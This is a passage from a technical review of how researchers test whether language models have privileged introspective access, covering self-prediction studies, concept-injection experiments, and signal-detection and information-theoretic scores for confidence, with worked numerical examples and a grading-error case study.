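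Nisbett and Wilson inferred that people in these experiments were applying a general theory of what influences people, rather than consulting a memory of what had influenced them, and that the observers had the same theory. Both groups were wrong here, but observers can also match a self-report that is accurate. When they do, its accuracy is not evidence of introspection.

For a language model, the observer is usually another model. Let A(X, M) be the accuracy of predictor X about model M. The privileged-access gap is

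gap(M) = A(M, M) − A(O, M),

where O is the best matched observer, meaning the most accurate one that sees the same input and has comparable resources. A model has privileged access, in this sense, when its gap is greater than zero.

In a hypothetical example, a small model and a large one each predict which of four options they will choose on each of 1,000 multiple-choice questions. A third model, about as capable as the large one, serves as an extra observer.

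| Predictor | Accuracy about the small model | Accuracy about the large model |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 61% | 70% |
| Large model | 52% | 88% |
| Third model | 50% | 88% |

The large model scores much higher on self-prediction than the small model, at 88% against 61%. But the third model predicts the large model just as well, so the large model's gap is zero. The large model usually picks the right answer, and any model that knows the right answer can predict that. The small model makes odder mistakes, which are hard for the other two to predict, and its gap is 61 − 52 = 9 points. Comparing scores along a row would be misleading, since the large model predicts itself 36 points better than it predicts the small one only because its own answers are easier to predict.

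An intervention that makes a model's answers more erratic will make them harder for both the model and the observer to predict, so the researcher should test the observer again after each intervention. Measuring a small gap reliably takes many questions. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of the small model's gap is about 2 points with 1,000 questions but about 5 with 200, and an error of 5 points would leave the result in doubt. If a researcher tries twenty observers, the best score will be partly luck, so it is safer to choose the observer on one set of questions and measure the gap on another.

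### What the observer may know and compute

An observer with a copy of the model's weights could run the copy and predict the model's answers almost perfectly. No model would then have an advantage over the observer, so the comparison has to limit what the observer can use. MIT CSAIL's *Introspective Interpretability* gives the observer the model's inputs and outputs and an equivalent amount of training and computation. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) counts a process as introspection if it yields information about the model's internal states more reliably than any process available to an outsider that uses the same amount of computation or less.

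They proposed this in reply to Comșa and Shanahan's *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025), which used a looser definition. Under that definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped cause it. Comșa and Shanahan tried two examples on Google's Gemini models. In one, they asked Gemini how it had written a poem about elephants, and its account included reading the poem aloud several times, which it could not have done. They attributed this to imitation of human writers and did not count it as introspection.

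The other example was sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the program picks each next token. At a low temperature, Gemini correctly reported that the setting was low, based on the consistency of its own replies. Comșa and Shanahan counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature had affected the text, which had then affected the report.

Song and colleagues compare this to taking a sleeping person's temperature and then showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but so can anyone else who reads the thermometer. In their first study, four GPT and Gemini models wrote a factual, neutral or "crazy" sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (video game creatures) at sampling temperatures from 0 to 2. Each model then judged whether its temperature had been high or low. The models nearly always answered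 "high" after a crazy sentence and "low" after a factual one, whatever the real setting. In a second study, models judged their own temperature no better than they judged other models' temperatures.

No model did better than chance in the second study, so the absence of a gap there is weak evidence. The first study is more informative because it identifies the cue the models used. Temperature was an unpromising choice anyway, because the program applies it after the network has finished computing, so the model can learn about it only from text that anyone can read.

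Observers may also lack information that the model has. *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026) mentions the model's training data and its initial random weights. If an observer predicts a model badly because the two learned from different data, the model's advantage in predicting itself may reflect the observer's unfamiliarity with it, which is a much less interesting finding than introspection.

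### Predicting one's own answers

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) made the best-known attempt to give the observer enough information. They asked models to predict a property of the answer they would give to a question, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. Asking for the whole answer would have been pointless, since the model could just answer the question. The models had to reply without written reasoning, and the researchers then asked them the original question separately to see their actual answers.

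Without training, the models predicted their own behaviour about as well as always guessing the most common response would. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30,000 examples of their own behaviour, which raised GPT-4o's average accuracy on new datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%. For the main comparison, they trained Meta's Llama 70B to predict its own behaviour and trained GPT-4o, generally the stronger model, to predict Llama's behaviour from the same number of examples. Llama's predictions were 17 percentage points more accurate than GPT-4o's.

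In a further experiment, more fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour. The model's self-predictions followed the new behaviour, although the fine-tuning had included no facts about the change. The models were poor at predicting their own longer outputs, such as stories, and training them in self-prediction did not help with related tasks such as coordinating with a copy of themselves.

This was a substantial gap, and the observer had unusually good information. But Llama and GPT-4o come from different companies and differ in many ways, so GPT-4o may have had trouble learning Llama's behaviour for reasons unrelated to introspection. Later comparisons between other pairs of models have been less favourable to introspection. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on claims about their own behaviour and about each other's. Qwen was as accurate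 about Llama as Llama was about itself, and the same was true in reverse.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compares models' predictions of their own behaviour with an outside analyst's predictions. When models received the measured history of their own behaviour, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with what they later did. Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the outside analyst with the same history, reached 0.28. The models also did no better with their own history than with another model's, so the useful information was in the history itself.

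Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, found a positive result without any fine-tuning. Their test suite, Introspect-Bench, has 796 items in four tasks:

- predicting one of the first ten words of a response
- predicting a choice in an ethical dilemma that the model will make after reasoning at length
- working out which of five similar questions led to a given response by the model
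- writing ten clues to a secret word so that a fresh copy of the model can guess it.

On average, models scored higher with themselves as the target than other models did with that same target (p = 0.021). The researchers chose questions that different models answer very differently, which makes it harder to succeed by guessing what any model would write.

However, they compared each model with an average of the others, which is easier to beat than the best one, and the others had no training on the model they were predicting. The dilemma task has a different weakness. GPT 5.2's predictions were closer to its eventual reasoned choices than its immediate answers were, which Naphade and colleagues take as proof that it has access to its long-term behaviour. But when they examined another model, Qwen3-32B, asking for a prediction spread its attention more widely over the text, which they suggest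 leads to a broader analysis of the dilemma. If so, the model may be getting closer to its reasoned choice by thinking harder about the dilemma, without knowing anything about itself.

### Judging one's own knowledge

A question such as "Do you know who this person is?" may not need inside information. Models know different things, but an outsider can use a person's fame to help predict whether a model will recognize the name. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) describes an earlier case study in which a model appeared to have one mechanism for deciding whether it knew a person or thing and another for retrieving facts about it. A double dissociation should detect this kind of separation, but Lindsey does not count it as introspection, because the first mechanism can work without examining the model's own activations.

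Knowledge of language makes a cleaner test, since researchers can measure it directly. A model assigns a probability to any sentence. Given two sentences, S₁ and S₂, that differ only in a grammatical detail, its implicit preference is

ΔDirect = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂).

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared this with the model's stated preference, ΔMeta, measured by asking questions such as "Which sentence is a better English sentence?" If a model's answers draw on its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its implicit preferences better than they match another model's.

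They tested 21 open models with between 1.5 billion and 405 billion weights, including some near-twins that differed only in their random starting weights. They analyzed only the 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed enough to leave room for a difference. A model's stated preferences matched the implicit preferences of similar models better than those of dissimilar ones. Because a model is most similar to itself, a simple comparison with other models would tend to make it look introspective. After the researchers controlled for similarity, models no longer had an advantage in matching their own implicit preferences. The same happened when models chose the next word in Wikipedia articles, recent news, nonsense sentences and random strings of words.

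This is a serious problem for any study whose only observer is a very different model, including Binder and colleagues' comparison of Llama with GPT-4o. The best observer is a near-twin of the model being tested. Song, Mahowald and Hu did not fine-tune their models, so their results leave open whether training could produce a real self-advantage. There was also little introspection to find in the grammar experiment, where the correlation between stated and implicit preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within a single model.

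Most models were nevertheless accurate about grammar by both methods. Models with fewer than 70 billion weights did better when the researchers compared sentence probabilities, and larger models did better when the researchers asked them. An intervention might well separate these two abilities. We would then learn something about how models handle grammar but nothing about self-knowledge, because a model can judge a sentence correctly without consulting the probabilities it would assign to it.

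### Predicting labels derived from activations

Another approach is to ask the model about its own activations. Ji-An and colleagues introduced a method in which researchers record a model's activations while it reads short descriptions of everyday acts, such as telling a crying baby "I loved her" or "I hated her". They train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell from the activations whether the act was wrong, and then sort the descriptions into two groups by the probe's score. The model sees up to several hundred descriptions labeled by group and labels new ones with better than chance accuracy. This looks like introspection because the labels come from the model's own activations.

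But the labels also reflect whether the act was wrong, and the model can judge that from the text. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this explanation by shuffling the right and wrong labels before training the probe. The new labels still came from the model's activations, but they no longer corresponded to anything obvious in the text. The model's accuracy fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

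Ji-An and colleagues had also used labels based on principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most. Singh and colleagues trained probes to predict these labels from the vectors that enter the first layer, before the model has combined information from different words. These input-only probes matched or beat the model when both had the same number of examples.

They got a similar result with a test by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned, for instance by saying that Rome is the capital of France. The model has to predict, on a three-level scale, how strongly its internal states reflect its own belief (Paris) and the claim in the prompt (Rome).

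| Predictor | Llama 3 70B, own belief | Llama 3 70B, planted belief | Gemma 3 27B, own belief | Gemma 3 27B, planted belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 46% | 54% | 48% | 42% |
| Probe that sees only "France" and "Rome" | 50% | 55% | 57% | 50% |

The probe had about 450 examples to learn from and the model had 30, so the probe was not a matched observer and the table does not measure a gap. The table does show that the names alone contain enough information to match the model's performance, which removes the original reason for crediting the model with introspection. The shuffled labels are also limited because they correspond to an arbitrary direction in the model's activations, which the model may not use in its processing. A model could fail to report that direction but still have access to more meaningful ones.

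### Detecting an injected concept

The difficulty in all these tasks is that the internal state depends on the input, so the input gives it away. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, avoided this with concept injection, which changes the model's activations while the text stays the same. He set four criteria for introspective awareness:

1. The report must be accurate.
2. It must depend causally on the state it describes.
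3. That dependence must not run through the model's own output, since a model might notice that it keeps writing about bread.
4. The model must represent the fact about its state before it puts that fact into words.

Lindsey did not claim to have demonstrated the last of these directly.

To make the vectors, he asked a model to "tell me about" each of 50 random words, recorded its activations just before it replied, and subtracted the average activations for other words. He then told the model that he could inject thoughts into its neural network and asked whether it detected one. On injection trials, he added a word's vector to the residual stream from just before this question until the end of the reply. A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and identified the concept.

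Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and the best layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the network. It reported no injections in 100 trials without one. The text was the same in both conditions, so someone who saw only the prompt could not tell them apart. If half the trials were injections, this observer would be right 50% of the time, and the model would be right at least (20% + 100%) / 2 = 60% of the time.

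Lindsey tested several simpler explanations for the model's reports of injected concepts. One was that injection makes the model more likely to answer yes to any question, but yes answers to unrelated questions did not increase. Another was that the model reports an injection because doing so gives it an opening to talk about the concept. When the prompt let it choose a concept to discuss even if it had detected nothing, it still succeeded on 18% of 50 trials. Random vectors had to be much stronger to produce any reports, and then did so on only 9 of 100 trials.

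The model still usually failed. It often missed weak injections, and strong ones could take over its reply or make it incoherent. After one injection of "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then said that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, 2 of 50 replies suggested awareness of the injected concept. Anthropic's base models, which had not yet been trained to act as assistants, showed no net ability to detect injections.

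Two further experiments brought the method closer to ordinary tasks. In one, Lindsey injected a concept while the model read an unrelated sentence, then asked it either to name the word it was thinking about or to copy the sentence. Opus 4.1 could often do both, so the injection had not simply replaced the sentence the model was reading. This design suits a dissociation study because it gives a task score and a self-report score for the same sentence.

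In the other experiment, he put an irrelevant word such as "bread" into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually answered that it was an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the inserted word, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and invent a reason for it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting bread afterwards, did not have this effect. The model seems to have been checking the word against its earlier activations. The best layer for this experiment was only a little over halfway through the network, which suggests the model relied on a different mechanism than in the other two.

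### Injected thoughts and manipulated prompts

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection provides privileged access by design. They object that every injection also puts the model into an unusual state, so a model that detects only that something is odd would give the same answers. To separate these possibilities, they added trials with no injection in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept, with lines such as "You can't stop thinking about" followed by the concept.

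When the only choices were an injection or nothing, several open models often reported manipulated prompts as injections. Gemma 3 27B never reported an injection when nothing had happened. It reported 11% of real injections and 49% of manipulated prompts. The researchers then added prompt manipulation as a third choice. With one wording of the question, Llama 3.1 70B gave these answers:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
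|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injection | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Prompt manipulation | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

After a real injection, the model was almost as likely to blame the prompt. With another wording, it performed close to chance overall and favoured "injection". Singh and colleagues conclude that a model could succeed in the two-choice test through a general sensitivity to irregularity. They do not claim to have shown that models cannot introspect.

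The table offers some positive evidence, since the model answered "injection" more than twice as often after an injection as after a manipulated prompt, although the results varied widely between concepts. But it failed to identify most of the manipulated prompts, which an observer could have spotted by reading them. The model may therefore have done poorly partly because it did not understand the three-way question, which would be little evidence about its access to its own activations. The researchers also could not test Anthropic's models. Lindsey's sentence-copying experiment, in which Claude models kept an injected concept separate from the text, is some evidence that they might have done better.

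Lederman and Mahowald, in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), argue that models can detect an anomaly without reliably identifying the injected concept, and often guess a common word. A commenter on the essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* proposes injecting a concept into one of five sentences and asking the model which one. A tendency to answer yes would not help the model here, and the commenter reports that larger models do better. However, the test would not rule out a general ability to find the odd sentence out.

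A thorough design would combine several controls. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) tests self-reports against a sham intervention, which is a random change meant to disturb the model as much as the real one, and against an observer that reads only the visible output. It also uses a probe on the same activations to check that they contain the information to be reported, and a model fine-tuned to succeed to check that the test can detect success. However, the random change properly matched the real one for only one of the eight models.

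The November 2026 review *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that privileged access is possible for certain tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. The newest models in the studies by Lindsey, Singh and colleagues, and Naphade and colleagues date from late 2025. Lindsey got his best results from the most capable models he tested, so these findings may underestimate models released in the second half of 2026.

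### Access without second-order computation

Singh and colleagues would not be satisfied by a model that only passed the three-way test. They also require second-order computation, in which one of the model's states represents something about another, such as "my answer was a guess". Privileged access cannot establish this, because everything a model does uses its activations. For example, a model that labels a film review as positive uses its own internal representation of the review's tone, but this is not usually called introspection.

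One example is a simple rule that produces the sentence "my activations were altered" whenever an activation vector is longer than some threshold. If injections make the vectors longer, this rule will detect them reliably, and no outsider with only the text could match it. But nothing in the rule represents the activations as the model's own. A system that really monitored its activations could give the same reports.

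Self-prediction has the same ambiguity. Binder and colleagues suggested that a model might predict its answer by self-simulation, which means computing the answer internally and then reading off the second character. The model would have an advantage over an observer who could not run it, but it would be using only its ordinary machinery for answering questions. Self-simulation could also produce half of a double dissociation without any separate mechanism for self-knowledge. If an ablation makes the model answer wrongly, the simulated answer will usually be wrong in the same way, so self-prediction will remain accurate while task performance falls.

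Singh and colleagues have no direct test for second-order computation, but they describe evidence that would support it. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other parts of the model should use it as information about the model's processing, for instance to hedge an answer. It should also be distinguishable from the cue that triggers it. In the threshold example, checking this would mean testing long vectors without an injection and injections that leave the length unchanged. They consider the most testable sign of second-order computation to be that the introspective mechanism can be separated from the first-order one. If so, a double dissociation experiment is itself a way to look for second-order computation, so researchers don't have to establish it beforehand, though they do have to establish privileged access.

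The second-order requirement depends on a demanding idea of introspection that not all philosophers share. Some think people learn about their own minds through the same kind of inference they use to understand others. Others think we find out whether we believe it is raining by considering whether it is raining. Comșa and Shanahan place their causal definition in the first tradition. If human self-knowledge works in either way, it seems unreasonable to require a language model to have a dedicated inner monitor. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the inferential view is easier to satisfy and direct their criticism at the stronger claim.

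The lighter view is also enough for many practical purposes. *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* describes a hypothetical person with "introspective blindsight", who reliably guesses the answers to questions about their own mind without any experience of looking inward. It is debatable whether that counts as introspection, but the guesses would be useful. A company could likewise use a model's reports to decide which answers to check, and would need a privileged-access gap only if it wanted something an outside evaluator could not provide as cheaply. But the objections about simulation and simple thresholds do matter for the separate-mechanisms claim.

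For an experiment on that claim, the most useful self-report is probably a forecast of whether the model's next answer will be correct. Self-simulation is not enough, because a model can simulate a wrong answer without recognizing that it is wrong. However, a model could still forecast accurately without inside information if some questions look hard. One remedy is to train an observer on the model's past successes and failures, then keep only new questions for which it rates success and failure as about equally likely. A different observer should measure the gap on those questions, because they were chosen to be ones the first could not predict.

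## Scoring self-knowledge separately from task success

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly and always replies "yes" when asked whether it knows the answer. Its replies match its results 80% of the time, so counting matches would give it a self-knowledge score of 80%, even though its replies carry no information about which answers are wrong.

This way of scoring can hide a dissociation or make one appear where none exists. If an ablation lowers the model's accuracy to 60%, its self-knowledge score also falls to 60%, so the ablation seems to have damaged both capacities. If another ablation makes the model reply "no" every time, the score falls to 20% while accuracy stays at 80%. This second ablation seems to have damaged only self-knowledge, even though the model had none to begin with.

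Real models come close to this. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) asked three commercial models trivia questions and, in separate conversations, asked them whether they knew the answers.

| Model | Correct answers | Replies that matched the result | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.7% | 90.7% | 0.68 |
| GPT 5.2 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 0.94 |
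| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.2% | 81.9% | 0.95 |

Gemini has the most matches but the lowest sensitivity, while Claude has the fewest matches and the highest sensitivity. If Gemini had replied "yes" to everything, its match rate would have been even higher, at 92.7%.

### Sensitivity and criterion

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well someone tells two things apart from how readily they give one of the answers. Let H₂ be the share of a model's right answers that it claims to know, and F₂ the share of its wrong answers that it claims to know. Then

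sensitivity: d′₂ = z(H₂) − z(F₂)

criterion: c₂ = −½ [z(H₂) + z(F₂)],

where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The subscript marks a Type 2 judgement, which is a judgement about one's own answer. Park and colleagues' figures imply that Gemini claimed to know about 97% of the answers it got right and 88% of those it got wrong. For Claude the shares were 84% and 53%. Claude claimed knowledge less often, but its claims were more informative.

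The same formulas, without the subscripts, measure competence when a task has two possible answers. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had three models make two-way judgements, such as whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some prompts warned that one answer carried a high risk. GPT-5's criterion fell below −0.6 or rose above 0.6, depending on which answer was risky. Across all models and tasks, d′ changed by a significant and practically important amount in only 4 of 27 comparisons.

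An intervention can therefore reduce accuracy without reducing competence. For example, if d′ stays at 1.68 while the criterion moves from 0 to 1, accuracy falls from 80% to 70%. This makes d′ a better measure of competence than accuracy in a two-choice task.

### One set of answers under every score

Suppose a model sorts 200 positive and 200 negative film reviews and is equally accurate on both kinds. It marks each answer "sure", meaning 90% confident, or "unsure", meaning 60%. An ablation then lowers its accuracy from 80% to 70%.

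| | Right, sure | Right, unsure | Wrong, sure | Wrong, unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before ablation | 240 | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| After ablation | 210 | 70 | 60 | 60 |

**Expected calibration error** (ECE) measures whether the stated percentages are right on average. The researcher sorts answers into bins by confidence and computes

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. Before the ablation, 85.7% of the "sure" answers and 66.7% of the "unsure" ones were right, so the error was 0.7 × 0.043 + 0.3 × 0.067 = 0.05. A model that always states 80% and is right 80% of the time has a perfect error of 0, even though its confidence cannot help anyone find its mistakes. Servajean and Servajean give the opposite case, a model that states 100% whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong. Its confidence identifies every mistake,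 but at 80% accuracy its calibration error would be about 0.20.

**AUROC2**, the area under the Type 2 curve, depends only on the order of the confidence percentages. The curve plots H₂ against F₂ for every possible confidence cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With only two confidence levels, the area is (1 + H₂ − F₂) / 2, which here gives (1 + 0.75 − 0.50) / 2 = 0.625. The earlier self-report score for the four models that forecast their sums was H₂ − F₂, so Model A's 0.88 corresponds to an AUROC2 of 0.94.

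**Meta-d′** expresses the same separation in the units of task sensitivity. Signal detection theory treats each review as producing one number, the evidence that it is positive. The evidence follows one bell curve for positive reviews and another for negative ones, with centres d′ apart. An ideal observer answers according to which side of the midpoint the evidence falls on, and is sure when it falls more than some distance k from the midpoint. Meta-d′ is the value m at which this observer would give the confidence ratings that the researcher actually recorded. In a symmetrical case like this one, m and k solve

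H₂ = Φ(m/2 − k) / Φ(m/2) and F₂ = Φ(−m/2 − k) / Φ(−m/2),

where Φ is the cumulative bell curve, the inverse of z. The solution is k = 0.49 and m = 1.21. The model's actual d′ is z(0.8) − z(0.2) = 1.68. The **M-ratio**, meta-d′ / d′, is therefore 0.72. This is the metacognitive efficiency that Fleming and colleagues measured in patients with prefrontal lesions.

**The information score** asks how much knowing the confidence reduces uncertainty about whether the answer is right. If an answer is right with probability p, the uncertainty in bits is

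H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The uncertainty about whether an answer is right, H(correct), is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0.722 bits for an answer with an 80% chance of being right. It is 0.592 bits among the "sure" answers and 0.918 among the "unsure" ones, for a weighted average of 0.690. Knowing the model's confidence therefore removes 0.032 bits of uncertainty. The score is this reduction divided by the original uncertainty, I(correct; confidence) / H(correct) = 0.032 / 0.722 = 0.045.

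| Score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that match the result ("sure" counted as "yes") | 70% | 67.5% |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| AUROC2 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Type 2 sensitivity, d′₂ | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| M-ratio | 0.72 | 1.16 |
| Information score | 0.045 | 0.047 |

In the same 800 answers, self-knowledge got worse when measured by matches or calibration error, stayed the same when measured by AUROC2, and improved by more than half when measured by the M-ratio. The always-yes model would have scored higher than this one on matches, 80% to 70%.

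### Correcting for task performance

The M-ratio rose because AUROC2 did not fall as it normally would have. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, explains that even an ideal observer cannot tell its lucky guesses from its unlucky ones. As d′ falls, guesses make up more of the answers, so AUROC2 falls too. When a model performs at chance, every right answer is a lucky guess, as *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) points out, so self-monitoring has nothing to detect. If the film-review model had kept its efficiency of 0.72 and still been sure of three-quarters of its right answers, its AUROC2 would have dropped to 0.57.

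If AUROC2 stays flat while accuracy falls, efficiency has therefore risen. Whether to call self-report "intact" depends on the claim. It is intact for the purpose of finding errors, because confidence separates right from wrong answers as well as before. For a claim about mechanisms, the rise in efficiency needs explaining. One possibility is that the ablation caused errors at the last step, after the model had weighed the evidence, and that the model could detect some of them afterwards.

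Servajean and Servajean show that the choice of score can change a study's conclusion. Besides judging sentiment, their three models judged whether a sentence came from speech or writing and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. The models rated each answer from 1 to 5, over 10,000 or 20,000 trials per task. AUROC2 mostly rose with task sensitivity, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, AUROC2 differed between tasks but the M-ratio did not, so a researcher using AUROC2 alone might have concluded that these models had better self-knowledge on some tasks than on others. In one comparison between two models on different tasks, AUROC2 was higher for one model and the M-ratio was higher for the other.

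Human data also favour the M-ratio. In *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition*, Rahnev (2025) tested 17 measures on existing experiments. AUROC2 was an average of 2.29 standard deviations higher for the easiest stimuli than for the hardest, although there is little reason to think that easier stimuli make people better at introspection. The M-ratio was 0.18 standard deviations lower, a slight overcorrection. Subtracting d′ from meta-d′, as in the disputed brain-stimulation studies, overcorrected more, by 0.58.

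The M-ratio therefore depends partly on performance. Guggenmos found the same slight decline in a large collection of confidence experiments, where the M-ratio fell by 0.08 for each additional unit of d′. The film-review model lost 0.63 units, which would raise its M-ratio by about 0.05 at that rate, compared with the 0.44 in the table. A slope measured across people may not hold for an ablated model, but the comparison suggests this bias is too small to explain a large effect.

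The problem is much worse near chance, because the ratio's denominator, d′, is close to zero. Guggenmos found that even among people with at least 400 trials and reasonable task performance, 2.4% had negative M-ratios and 4% had values above 1.5. An intervention meant to impair the task and spare self-report should therefore leave performance well above chance.

An M-ratio can also exceed 1. A ratio of 1 describes an observer whose evidence follows bell curves and who learns nothing more after answering. *Information-Theoretic Measures of Metacognition* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2025) compares hypothetical observers who are all 70% accurate. The responses of an observer with bell-curve evidence carry 0.18 bits of information about the right answer, while those of an observer who either knows the answer for certain or guesses carry 0.40 bits. Recalling facts may often be closer to knowing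 or guessing, so a model could exceed 1 on factual questions without any special faculty for monitoring itself.

### Open-ended questions

Meta-d′ needs a task with two possible answers, because the researcher has to measure d′ from the choices and meta-d′ from the confidence ratings. An open question such as "Which city does David Soul come from?" doesn't offer two answers to choose between. The information score works for both kinds of task. *Metacognitive Information Theory* (Dayan, 2023) introduced it and offered two ways to correct it for performance. One divides by the information that an ideal observer with the same d′ would have, which resembles the M-ratio. The other divides by H(correct), as above. Dayan recommends the second when the confidence rating draws on information unavailable to the original decision, which could happen if a language model rereads its answer before rating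 it.

Dividing by H(correct) keeps the score well below 1 in many two-choice tasks. A model that knows its answer is wrong also knows which answer is right, so if it picks the answer it rates more likely, its confidence never falls below 50%. At 70% accuracy, it scores highest by being certain of 40% of its answers and guessing the other 60%. The guesses leave 0.6 of the original 0.88 bits unresolved, so the score cannot exceed 0.32. At 80% accuracy the limit is 0.45. An ablation that lowers accuracy therefore lowers the highest possible score. Meyen and colleagues propose dividing by the attainable amount instead, which would raise the film-review model's score from 0.10 to 0.15. The limit doesn't apply to open-ended questions, where a model can recognize a wrong answer without knowing the right one.

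The information score also rises when the confidence scale has more levels and the model uses them well, so the number of levels must stay the same across conditions. Small samples inflate the score because confidence and correctness can appear related by chance. To correct for this, researchers shuffle the confidence ratings many times and subtract the average score of the shuffled data from the original score.

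| Score | What it corrects for | Where it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | Neither accuracy nor sensitivity | Checking whether stated percentages can be taken literally |
| AUROC2 | Overall confidence | Any task, if accuracy is about equal across conditions |
| d′₂ and c₂ | Readiness to claim knowledge | Yes-or-no self-reports, if accuracy is about equal |
| M-ratio | Overall confidence and, mostly, task sensitivity | Two-choice tasks performed well above chance |
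| I / H(correct) | Uncertainty due to the overall success rate | Open-ended questions, with a fixed number of confidence levels |

Before the experiment, researchers should check that any of these scores they plan to use falls when they deliberately corrupt the confidence ratings. Rahnev lowered confidence by one point on a few randomly chosen right answers and raised it by one point on a few wrong ones. In one dataset, corrupting 2% of the trials this way lowered meta-d′ from 1.14 to 0.98, and corrupting 6% lowered it to 0.72. If a score does not fall in this test, its stability after an ablation is weak evidence that self-knowledge survived.

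### A ranking that depended on the grader

A suitable score can still give the wrong answer if the researcher has marked the task incorrectly. The best example is Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, a study of four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, at seven sampling temperatures, for a total of 224,000 trials. (Temperature affected accuracy more than it affected self-monitoring in three of the four models.) The models did not state their confidence. Cacioli used the average log probability of the tokens in each answer:

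confidence = (1/L) × Σ log p(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens),

where L is the number of tokens.

The first version of the study used the M-ratio. Since the questions were open-ended, the analysis treated "correct" and "incorrect" as the two categories to distinguish, and confidence as the response. That made d′ and meta-d′ two summaries of the same table of confidence against correctness, so their ratio was bound to be close to 1. The small differences between models reflected whether confidence varied more among right or wrong answers, not efficiency. The mistake is easy to make. Cacioli's companion paper, *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026), had suggested a similar comparison as a promising next step.

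The second version replaced the M-ratio with the information score. At a temperature of 1, models that were less accurate on TriviaQA had more informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00 between accuracy and the information score. This looked like evidence that competence and self-monitoring could be separate, and could even trade off.

But the automated grader had been marking down long answers. It accepted an answer only if the whole text closely matched a reference, so it tended to reject a correct name inside a full sentence. Compared with human judgements, it had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed the grader to accept any answer that contained the reference. The TriviaQA results changed as follows:

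| Model | Accuracy, old grader | Accuracy, corrected | Information score, old grader | Information score, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama 3 8B Base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

Mistral had been the least accurate model with the most informative confidence, but it fell to third on the information score. The correlation weakened to −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions. With only four models, even −0.80 means little, since 4 of the 24 possible orderings give a value at least that low.

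Mistral's AUROC2 also fell after the correction, from 0.855 to 0.792, because its confidence had been lower on the answers that the grader wrongly rejected than on those it accepted. Some of Mistral's apparent self-knowledge therefore reflected the grader's mistakes, probably because both the grader and the average token probability were sensitive to how Mistral phrased its answers. An ablation that made a model wordier could similarly lower its measured accuracy while its measured self-knowledge held steady or rose, making it look as if the ablation had impaired the task and spared self-report. Checking a sample of the grades in every condition, including some rejected answers, would help guard against this.

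The correction did not remove every error. In a further check covering seven models, 18.4% of the answers that the new grader rejected were actually correct, and this rate varied by a factor of 2.4 between models. A more robust finding is that some models' confidence is more useful than others'. When Cacioli kept only the half of the answers with the highest confidence, accuracy rose by 26.3 percentage points for Llama 3 Base and by 17.4 for Gemma. The information score and the simpler AUROC2 both ranked the models in the order of these gains, so using the information score did not change this conclusion.

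### Matching accuracy by difficulty

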